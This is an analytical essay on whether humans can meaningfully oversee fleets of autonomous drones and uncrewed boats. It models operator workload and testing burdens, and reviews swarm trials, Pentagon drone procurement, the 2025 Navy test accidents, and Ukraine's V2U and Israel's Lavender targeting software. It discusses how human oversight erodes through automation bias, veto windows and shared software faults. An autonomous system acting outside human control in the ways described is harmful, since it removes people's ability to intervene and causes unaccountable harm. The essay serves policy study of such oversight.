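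The cut was smallest in the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, but they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected aircraft already in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the experiment shows that an operator can be the bottleneck even when she has nothing else to do.

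### A hundred vessels and one operator

The Navy reported one intervention of concern every 42 hours in its Pacific deployment. If each vessel in a fleet needed help at that rate and each call took 15 minutes, the original formula would give 42/0.25 + 1, or 169 vessels for one operator.

That would work if the vessels took turns. Suppose instead that calls arrive at random, that they vary in length around the 15-minute average, and that one operator answers them in order. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue, and it gives the following results:

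| Vessels | One call every | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 minutes | 30% | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 25 minutes | 60% | 22 minutes |
| 125 | 20 minutes | 74% | 44 minutes |
| 150 | 17 minutes | 89% | about 2 hours |

The wait becomes long well before the fleet reaches 169 because the operator cannot save up her idle time. If no vessel calls for an hour, that hour does nothing for the three vessels that call together afterwards. In this model the average wait is the length of a call multiplied by the ratio of her busy time to her idle time. At 60% busy the ratio is about 1.5, and at 89% it is more than 8. (The model is somewhat too gloomy for the largest fleet, because a vessel that is already waiting can't call again. Allowing for that brings the wait at 150 vessels down to about an hour and a quarter.)

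Some calls also wait much longer than the average. With 100 vessels, the operator answers about 40% of calls at once, but 12% wait more than an hour. Operators also perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, according to studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. In this example, an operator passes 70% at about 118 vessels. If she needs five extra minutes per call to work out what the vessel has been doing, the formula's limit falls from 169 vessels to 127, and a fleet of 150 would produce calls faster than she could answer them.

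Some calls can't wait at all. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors for self-driving cars that are about to merge, and counts any call that isn't taken immediately as a failure. If the calls from the 100 vessels were like this, a single operator would miss 37% of them because she was already busy. Missing less than 1% would take four operators, each busy only 15% of the time. Urgent calls therefore require a navy to pay for people who mostly sit and watch, which is when people lose track of a situation.

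The model underestimates waits in combat because it assumes that vessels call for help independently. A storm or a jammer affects many vessels at once. If bad weather cut the neglect time of all 100 vessels from 42 hours to ten, they would call about ten times an hour, and one operator can answer only four of those calls. After eight hours, more than 30 vessels would be waiting. An enemy can also time an attack so that many vessels need help at once. If ten vessels are attacked together and each call takes 15 minutes, the last one waits two and a quarter hours.

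Planners of self-driving cars face the same problem. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles need help at once and the United States has 19,072 remote drivers to provide it.

Sharing a pool of operators across a large fleet helps. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models remote support for driverless taxis and finds that a fleet of 1,000 needs at most 1,000 operators even in the most extreme case, with a batch size of 500, and may need far fewer. Taxis are built to be interchangeable, so an operator can serve any of them, but a navy gets the same benefit only if its operators understand every model and software version in the pool.

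### What the swarm trials measured

Military drones still usually need at least one operator per aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026), which cites DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper also describes a DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

Another DARPA programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), involved much larger numbers. It sent small drones and ground robots into mock towns to search buildings and deal with simulated enemies. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021, and concluded that one person can. A second team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), treats the same exercise as a test of whether one operator can command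 more than 150 vehicles.

The commander in the first study wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan made up of "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander started each phase of the plan and added tactics as information came in. Software could choose which robots carried out a tactic, and the robots found their own routes.

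Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room, and an algorithm turned these into a workload estimate every five seconds. About 3% of the 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload. The share rose to 16% during the 35 minutes when senior visitors were watching and the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. Some of the increase was probably due to stress, which also raises heart rate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an earlier model for visual workload, although they expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job.

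Workload seems to have followed the number of problems more closely than the number of robots. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to allocate robots and had to pick out simulated drones one by one, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, is therefore a poor guide if it is measured only while the automation is working, because oversight matters most when the automation fails.

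The trials are good evidence that one person can set a large group of robots moving, though with several qualifications:

- Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years.
- The number of robots counts those used over a session, not those moving at once. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the visitors left, when the team had added 30 simulated ones.
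- The largest force, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders who split the town between them.
- Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders.
- Printed tags, similar to barcodes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot that read a tag correctly knew what it had found.

Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, adding ground robots increased workload and often reduced overall performance. She noted that aircraft meet fewer obstacles than ground robots do. Uncrewed vessels probably fall in between, because they have open water around them but must follow traffic rules.

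More recent work suggests that sudden changes in the size of a group matter as well as the size itself. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones differed by two from one clip to the next, but it fell after increases of eight or more and improved after decreases of the same size. After a small decrease, people kept reporting a higher workload than the new number would normally cause.

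The task was deliberately simple, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring. Still, a military operator would face jumps like these whenever she took over a colleague's machines. If two people each watch 12 drones and one has to leave, the other suddenly has 24. A staffing rule based on the average number of machines per person would not account for such jumps.

### Six people for one drone, or one person for three boats

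These ratios look very different from current practice in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. Each drone has a pilot. Someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

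Part of the gap arises because the OFFSET figure covers one commander and leaves out the support crew, whereas CSIS counts the whole team. Another part arises because a pilot who steers by camera can't look away, so the neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one. Better autopilots could change that quickly, but they would replace only the pilot. The engineer would still have to prepare each payload and the commander to judge each attack, so the number of people per strike would fall much more slowly than the number of pilots.

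In *The Department of Defense's Roadmap to Mass Autonomy*, Campbell and McCubrey complain of "significant hand waving" about staffing. They write that planners assume both that large fleets will save personnel and that the control software will be ready in time. Campbell and McCubrey also expect units to need people who can reconfigure the machines' software in the field, work that is not included in fan-out.

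Demonstrations with boats are more modest. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes a test organised by the Pentagon's Joint Staff in which one operator directed three boats, made by the American firm MARTAC, to swarm a target. It describes the operator as "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", so it is unclear whether the boats needed approval before they moved in.

Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same event. The boats patrolled in zigzags and used onboard software to look for vessels acting as threats. When one boat confirmed a contact, its message to the others triggered the swarm, and all three closed in and held formation around the vessel. The article calls the swarming fully autonomous and doesn't mention an operator.

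If both accounts describe the same run, the operator may have given a general instruction beforehand and then watched. That would be useful, but it would not show that one person had checked what three boats were chasing. Both articles are from the trade press and enthusiastic about the technology, and neither reports the operator's workload, the number of false detections or the size of the crew ashore. To settle this, an independent evaluator could add a few harmless boats that resemble the threat and record whether the operator stops the swarm in time.

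### Moving machines and judging targets

Fan-out is a reasonable guide to supervising movement. A vessel that gets into trouble can often slow down or hold position until someone answers, so a 22-minute wait delays it but may do no harm. Better navigation software also lengthens the neglect time, which lets one person supervise more vessels.

Judging targets is different because the work grows with the number of decisions. A vessel that can sail for a month without help still requires a new decision each time it finds a possible target. If 30 boats each find one within the same ten minutes, and a careful judgement takes five minutes, one commander would need two and a half hours to judge them all. To finish within those ten minutes, the commander could spend an average of only 20 seconds on each target.

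A right of veto doesn't remove the problem. If each boat gave notice 30 seconds before firing, as the simulated aircraft did in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, and all 30 boats gave notice at once, the commander would have one second for each. The biggest cause of delay in that experiment was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed them. In a veto system, the same lapse would let an attack go ahead.

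An operator who can easily steer a group of vessels could therefore still have far too many to oversee their targeting. A claim that one person can control 100 vessels means little unless we know which decisions that person makes and how many can arise at once.

### Commanding the group

Designers make large numbers of machines manageable by letting operators command groups. In another OFFSET experiment, reported in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), an operator marked the regions that mattered, and the robots divided the exploration among themselves without constant supervision. In the formula, a group that manages itself this way counts as roughly one machine, so adding robots to it takes little of the operator's attention.

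The drawback is that she no longer sees what each machine is doing or why. Adams and colleagues describe an interface that colours each robot by its current tactic and shows its battery, payload and tactic when the commander hovers over it. But the exercise involved too many objects to display together, so the commander could hide whole classes of them. Hunt and colleagues note that summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to look at individual machines to diagnose faults.

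An operator might oversee 50 boats searching a bay, one of which has salt on its camera and labels every fishing boat as hostile. Her group display shows that all 50 boats are in position and the search is 90% complete, but not that most of the hostile labels come from a single boat. If she approves an attack on "the hostile group to the north", she is relying on a judgement she can't examine, made by a boat she has no reason to check. She would fail the information test and the understanding test, even though she has the power and plenty of time to stop the attack.

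Supporters of group command can reply, much as Hepworth and colleagues do, that commanders have always directed people they can't watch. Nobody calls a captain's control of 100 soldiers meaningless because she doesn't approve each shot, and an officer who tried to approve every shot would probably command badly.

This is a good argument for movement. It also works when the commander has identified the target herself, such as a particular warship, and the group only has to work out how to reach it. It is much weaker when the machines decide what counts as a target. The captain's soldiers are themselves answerable for that judgement. They also serve under lieutenants and sergeants, who each watch a small number of people and can report that something looks odd without being asked, whereas a swarm commander has software in place of all these junior leaders.

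Soldiers also tend to make different mistakes. If one mistakes a fishing boat for a raider, the person beside him may well notice the nets. Fifty uncrewed boats with the same software and the same view are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation to the operator.

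## Is there time to refine each system as fleets grow?

When fifty boats share a fault, one repair can fix them all, but someone needs time to develop it. A factory with a large enough order can double its output of drone boats in a year or two. An engineer needs longer than that to learn why a boat misreads rain, test ranges have limited water, and a crew has to see hundreds of encounters before it knows when to distrust its machines. If a navy buys ten times as many boats while its engineers, ranges and practised crews only double, each boat gets a fifth of the attention that earlier boats got. Field tuning would then work for prototypes but fail for fleets large enough to matter in a war.

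This argument is too pessimistic because engineers refine designs rather than individual boats. When they correct how a boat tracks a ship behind its antenna, they can send the correction to every identical boat overnight, with almost no extra work for the thousandth copy. Their work grows when the fix might behave differently, such as on another type of boat, with another software version or in another sea. Training also grows with the number of crews, because each has to learn what the fix changed.

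### The same thousand boats, refined four times or 240 times

Two hypothetical navies each own 1,000 boats and update the boats' software every quarter. One navy has a single type of boat in a single sea, so it has four updates a year to check. The other has 20 types, and each type works in three environments, for example the Baltic, the Persian Gulf and the open Pacific. It has 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations of type, environment and update to check each year, 60 times as many for the same number of boats.

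The figure of 240 is an upper estimate because some updates concern only one type, and a steering rule that works on one boat will often work on another that runs the same software. But those boats can still differ in how tightly they turn and where the mast blocks the antenna, so a check on one type never fully covers the rest.

Crews don't benefit from copying in the same way. Suppose one operator supervises 20 boats and it takes five people to fill each post around the clock. A fleet of 1,000 boats needs 250 operators. If each operator spends a day learning the changes in each new version, and there are four versions a year, the navy with one type spends 1,000 working days a year on this training. If each operator in the other navy covers three types, it spends 3,000. Doubling the fleet doubles both figures, unless each operator also supervises more boats. The worry about scarce attention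 is therefore largely right about crews, though partly wrong about engineers.

Ukraine uses roughly 400 types of drone. Updating each type once a quarter would produce 1,600 new versions a year, not counting any adapted to different environments. Many are simple machines that a pilot steers by camera, so the pilot's skill handles much of what software would otherwise have to be tuned to do. If their makers add software that steers or picks out targets, each type will need far more refinement than it does now.

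### What it takes to verify one fix

Suppose engineers believe an update has halved the rate of bad encounters from the Pacific deployment's 7.7% to 3.85%. A trial could mislead them by showing an improvement that was only luck. The usual 5% significance level limits the chance of this to one in 20 when the update has made no difference. A trial could also miss a real improvement, and a test with 80% power limits the chance of that to one in five. If the encounters before and after the update are separate and independent, the number needed in each group is approximately

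(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The formula gives about 570 encounters, and a slightly more exact version gives about 580. The navy would need 580 before the fix and another 580 after it. The whole Pacific deployment recorded 183, and at that pace its four vessels would take about 17 months to collect either group.

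Improvements also become harder to verify as the boats get better. Detecting a halving of a 1% rate of bad encounters would take about 4,700 encounters in each group, because a small sample would contain hardly any bad ones.

A large fleet collects encounters much faster. The Pacific vessels averaged one each every three and a half days. If all 1,000 boats in each imaginary fleet met traffic at that rate, the time needed to test an update would depend on how many boats shared a type and a sea:

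| Fleet of 1,000 boats | Checks a year | Boats of each type in each sea | Time to record 580 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type, one sea | 4 | 1,000 | 2 days |
| One type, three seas | 12 | 333 | 6 days |
| 20 types, three seas | 240 | 17 | About 4 months |

With one type of boat, the navy knows within a week whether a software update worked. With 20 types in three seas, it needs four months, but the next update arrives after three months, so the navy would keep replacing software before learning whether it worked. It could update less often, but then known faults would stay in the boats for longer.

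These times are optimistic because they assume that every boat is at sea all year and that encounters are independent, though encounters in the same storm are not. Somebody also has to judge each encounter. At ten minutes per encounter, a check of 580 encounters takes 97 hours, so 240 checks a year would take about 23,000 hours, or full-time work for around 14 mariners. A navy can afford that, but it would find it much harder to obtain enough encounters for each combination.

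The US Navy is buying 30 medium vessels, ten from each of three makers. This purchase is closer to the 20-type fleet than its small size suggests. Ten vessels would need about 200 days at sea to record 580 encounters, even if they all ran the same software in the same waters.

### What simulation can take over

Simulation can reduce these numbers considerably. If engineers run the old and new software on the same recorded encounters, the weather and traffic are identical, so any difference comes from the software. If the update fixes half the encounters that went badly and makes none worse, about 200 recordings would give the same 80% power, because six changed outcomes, all improvements, are enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 183 Pacific encounters would almost be enough, provided the Navy kept the raw sensor data.

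A replay becomes less reliable once the new software steers differently from the old. The other ship in the recording reacted to the old manoeuvre, so testers have to model how its crew would have reacted to the new one. Simulated crews that always obey the collision rules would make the software look better than it is.

Simulators work best for testing steering logic. They can run thousands of crossings at slightly different angles and speeds, including ones too dangerous to stage with real boats, and they can repeat every old test after each change. But most of the interventions of concern in the Pacific involved something other than steering decisions, such as sensing or machinery. Engineers can simulate spray on a lens or rain on a radar screen only as well as they understand it, and they need measurements from each sea to check the simulation. A simulator also won't reveal a corroding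 cable, or one company's software misreading another's messages, unless somebody thinks to include the fault.

The Navy may also be short of testing tools. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined testing in Navy shipbuilding and found that the Navy has no cohesive plan for investing in digital test capabilities, so it risks lacking the tools it says it needs.

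Simulators can also show crews recorded failures, as long as engineers keep the simulator's software at the same version as the boats'.

### How fast the Pentagon is buying

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023 as a response to China's larger forces. The moderator of a Brookings event (2025) recalled that it aimed to field numerous "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems by August 2025. The target was multiple thousands, but officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that hundreds had arrived.

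The Pentagon classifies the exact number, according to The Washington Times (2025), which also reports that Replicator's supporters credit it with changing how the department buys equipment. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. Asia Times, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the shortfall to delays, rising costs and trouble with software. If so, software problems also held up deliveries, which counts against the simplest form of the worry, that factories will keep producing machines whether or not they work.

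The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to a commentary in Defense One (2026). The group had $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for roughly $54 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the growth because some of the request would pay for work that other offices used to fund. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together money for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

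Congress has not provided the $54 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the administration put most of it in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In June, a House committee approved $1 billion for the group through the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate's version would add $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

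Senate Republican leader John Thune said in November that it was still an open question whether his party had the votes for the reconciliation bill, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that reconciliation appears to be at a dead end and that the deadline for funding the government is 11 December.

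Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget, so its purchases will probably grow quickly, though by far less than the request implied. The Pentagon may also find money elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap autonomous ones, as Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*.

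Refinement also depends on whether funding is one-time or annual. A navy buys a boat once but has to pay testers, software engineers and instructors every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, and notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. If the navy buys boats with one-time funds and its annual budget doesn't grow to match, it could own a large fleet without the people to refine it.

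The Navy's schedule for its medium unmanned surface vessels (MUSVs) is fast, but the planned fleet is fairly small. *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy chose seven firms in late May 2026 to test vessels at sea. Four months later it awarded production agreements to three of them, and it expects the first deliveries by the end of September 2027. *5 Navy MUSV Updates GovCons Can't Afford to Miss* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026) gives a planned fleet of 47 by fiscal 2031. A navy could refine 47 vessels quite thoroughly over several years if it kept the number of designs small.

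The Navy is now looking for more designs. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reports that the next round of tests will have easier requirements so that more companies can compete. The Navy dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea, neither of which concerns how well a vessel perceives other boats. More competition may well bring better and cheaper vessels, but it also gives the Navy more types to refine and fewer vessels of each type to learn from.

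### Fewer people to check the tests

The armed services run most of their own weapon tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a separate Pentagon office that does not buy the weapons, has overseen those tests for more than four decades. It provides a second opinion on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) put the earlier workforce at 94 employees, while the GAO counted 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's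 *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. That is 1.6 programmes per person with 106 civilians, and nearly six with 30. These ratios are rough because the staff totals include administrative staff, and Breaking Defense reports that the list later shrank too. A shorter list reduces the workload but leaves some weapons without the second opinion.

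GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle, and some had to assess weapons outside their expertise. They told the auditors that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Some feared that the services would use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid certain tests.

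This evidence comes from people who lost colleagues, and it includes no count of weapons that failed as a result. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the second opinions without making weapons less safe, since the services would still test them. Hegseth may also be right that some of the work was redundant. But with drones, the office must assess new designs, frequent software changes and the effects of enemy radio jamming, and the GAO found that the cuts left gaps in expertise in areas such as electronic warfare. An office with 30 civilians could hardly examine 240 combinations a year, so it would have to choose a few and trust the services on the rest.

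### The California tests of 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy test. The uncrewed vessel's engine started, and the vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command" to turn the engine on. The Navy halted the activity to review safety and added new procedures. It did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, and it declined to identify the vessel. Four people told David Jeans of Reuters that BlackSea Technologies had made it.

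A few weeks later, again off California, the Navy held a test to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats, including some from BlackSea and its rival Saronic. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat in the footage as approaching at high speed.

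A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the systems aboard the boats and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes or the pause, and described its tests as competitive and iterative.

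Some of the facts suggest that haste contributed to the accidents, because the Navy was buying boats in quantity before their software was dependable. According to Jeans, BlackSea was building dozens of its boats a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. In April, the Navy's purchasing unit publicised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled the boats. In July, people in the programme were still struggling with problems as basic as one boat stopping in the path of another.

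Still, two accidents are not enough evidence that a slower programme would have avoided them. Nobody has published how many test runs went well, or how often similar accidents happen when engineers have more time. The public account of the causes relies on a preliminary finding and anonymous sources. Tests are also meant to find faults, and it is much better for a boat to stall off California than in the Taiwan Strait. It is harder to excuse the failure to keep people clear of a vessel that could start its engine, because a simple precaution, such as isolating the engine during a tow, could have prevented the capsizing however fast the programme moved.

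The reported causes have more to do with variety than with speed. If the account given to Jeans is right, the trouble arose where one company's boat had to exchange messages with another company's software. Engineers have to test each new pairing of boat and software separately, even if both products have worked well elsewhere. Five boat models and four software packages make 20 possible pairings.

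Human oversight requires a channel for the operator to command the boat, but in the capsizing, the boat obeyed a command that apparently nobody intended to send. Giving people more power to intervene therefore adds another part of the system for engineers to refine.

### The case for fielding sooner

Those who favour speed can argue that larger fleets gather evidence faster. A thousand identical boats record more encounters in a day than the four Pacific vessels did in five months. Some faults are too rare to appear in any affordable trial, and a navy will discover them only by using many boats for a long time. On this view, a navy cannot fully refine its boats before fielding them, because only a fielded fleet can supply the evidence it needs.

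The GAO gives this argument some support. Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the GAO recommended the Navy adopt the iterative methods of commercial companies, which keep revising a product as users respond to it. The Navy has begun to put 47 separate robotics programmes under one office, which could also reduce the work of refining systems if the office gets the programmes to share software.

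Delay can also lead to deaths. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Michael said that the United States wants machines that can hunt for mines by themselves in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Until it has them, sailors may have to enter minefields. Ukraine's drone boats were far from perfect, but Jeans says they effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. They were mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, so their success is evidence for fielding simple boats early, but much weaker evidence about boats that act on their own.

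At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. Michael agreed that the directive needed updating and expected its rules to change more often. If they do, testers and commanders will have to keep up with new rules as well as new software.

The argument from data is sound for boats that sail every day. But Replicator's machines were meant mainly for a war with China, and a navy may keep much of such a fleet in storage, recording nothing, until that war begins. A drone that destroys itself in an attack makes one decision and often destroys the evidence about its target. Even a busy fleet mostly collects data on traffic in peacetime, when nobody is jamming it and no hostile crews are disguising themselves as fishermen.

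Data also improve the boats only if somebody finds out what really happened. A thousand boats that fail to detect small craft will produce a lot of data in which everything looks normal. Fielding sooner makes the most sense for tasks in which mistakes are easy to notice and do little damage. It makes much less sense for choosing targets, because a navy would be learning from mistakes that had already hurt or killed people.

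### When every copy has the same fault

The copying that lets a fix reach 1,000 boats overnight will also spread a fault to all of them. Suppose each boat has a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If the failures are independent, about ten boats will fail each night, and practically never more than 30. If the failures instead come from a single software fault that some condition, such as an unusual jamming signal, triggers one night in a hundred, the average is still ten boats a night, but the entire fleet fails at once.

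Ordinary testing is poor at finding such faults. If a fault never appears in 580 encounters, testers can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 0.5% of encounters. A fleet of 1,000 boats has roughly 280 encounters a day at the Pacific rate, so a fault just under that limit would appear more than once a day. A fault that depends on a rare condition might not appear until that condition occurs, and then it could affect every boat nearby.

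Civilian computing has already had a failure like this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but many of the computers could not restart properly until somebody repaired them by hand. If a faulty update disabled an uncrewed boat in the middle of the Pacific, nobody would be aboard to repair it.

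Variety offers some protection, because in the fleet of 20 types a fault in one type disables at most 50 boats, provided the other 19 run different software. If all 20 types carry the same autonomy package, the navy has the extra work of refining 20 types and is still exposed to a single fault in the package. A diverse fleet is less likely to fail all at once than a standardised one, but the navy knows less about each boat and has less chance to refine it properly. Two or three independent software packages, each on hundreds of boats, would probably be better than either extreme.

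A shared fault is most dangerous when it affects how boats classify targets. If an update makes every boat mistake a common kind of fishing boat for a raider, operators across the fleet will receive the same false alert on the same day. Each will have less time to check it, and no other boat will contradict it. An enemy who captures one boat can also take his time searching it for such a fault. If he finds one, he can use it against the other 999 until the navy notices, writes a fix and sends it to every boat. He may also be jamming the radio links needed to deliver it.

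## What has happened to human oversight where these systems are in use?

Jamming cuts the link between pilots and their drones in Ukraine, which gives both armies a reason to build drones that can continue without a pilot. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran make it possible to apply the five tests of oversight (information, understanding, time, power to intervene and accountability) outside trials. But the evidence is thin, because armies rarely publish how long anyone looked at a target, and most accounts come from officials, manufacturers, anonymous soldiers or analysts arguing for a change in policy.

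### Ukraine and Russia

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Most of them fall or drift off course if they lose their continuous link to a pilot. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine there.

One way to deal with jamming is to automate only the end of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target, such as an armoured vehicle, and marks it on the screen. Software then keeps the target in the middle of the picture and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the video for the last 500 metres, a drone flying at 100 km/h completes the attack in 18 seconds with nobody able to stop it.

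The drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition because the pilot chose the vehicle. He could have all the information and time he needed before marking it, and he and his commander still answer for the attack. They lose only the power to intervene, for 18 seconds. That matters if the vehicle's crew climbs out to surrender, but gunners have long accepted a similar gap, since an artillery shell can be in the air for a minute and can't be recalled. A shell can miss, but the newer danger is that the drone's software loses the vehicle in smoke and locks onto a car beside it, which a shell can't do.

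The same feature is much more serious if it takes over earlier. A drone that loses its link ten kilometres out has six minutes left to fly, and the target vehicle may have driven away by the time it arrives. If the software can then look for another vehicle, the pilot has chosen only a type of target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon.

Russia's V2U may have crossed that line. CSIS calls it fully autonomous and says Russia is already fielding such systems, but the same analysis says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. These statements conflict unless they rely on different standards. CSIS seems to reserve "end-to-end" autonomy for a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. A weapon that cannot do all of this can still meet the American definition,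 which requires only that it select and engage targets without further human input. A drone that somebody launches towards a stretch of road to hit any truck it finds would qualify.

Much of the public information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine wrecks. Investigators can tell from a wreck that a drone carried a camera and a powerful computer, but not whether somebody chose the target before launch. The best evidence would be a documented attack in which a V2U picked a target that no person had selected, and CSIS doesn't describe one. If the reports are right, the Russians who launch a V2U can no longer intervene once it is out of contact. Their information and understanding depend on what they knew beforehand about the area and the software.

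CSIS also says that Russia has developed the V2U without the West's ethical or regulatory limits. This overstates how strict the American limits are, because Directive 3000.09 would allow the Pentagon to field such a drone if it passed the required tests and reviews.

### Gaza

Targeting software works at an earlier stage. It proposes a target, a person approves it, and somebody then attacks with an aircraft, a missile or a gun. Because the software doesn't fire, it falls outside the American definition as usually read. CSIS wants the definition to include software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that needs a person to approve each target would still fall outside it. Yet CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include most targeting software. The difference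 matters because the person approving a target can spend an hour checking it or only glance at it.

The best-known example is Israel's Lavender. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 early in the war. According to them, the army checked a sample, found the software was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man.

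The army denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender is, but they may conflict less about the review, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. The army's records could show how often its personnel followed those rules.

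If the officers are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. With one name in ten wrong, 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Confirming that each target was a man would have removed only the women, leaving in any male teacher who used a militant's old phone. Even spending 20 minutes on this check would have caught no more mistakes. Lack of time was therefore only part of the problem, because the officers didn't look at anything that could have shown the software was wrong.

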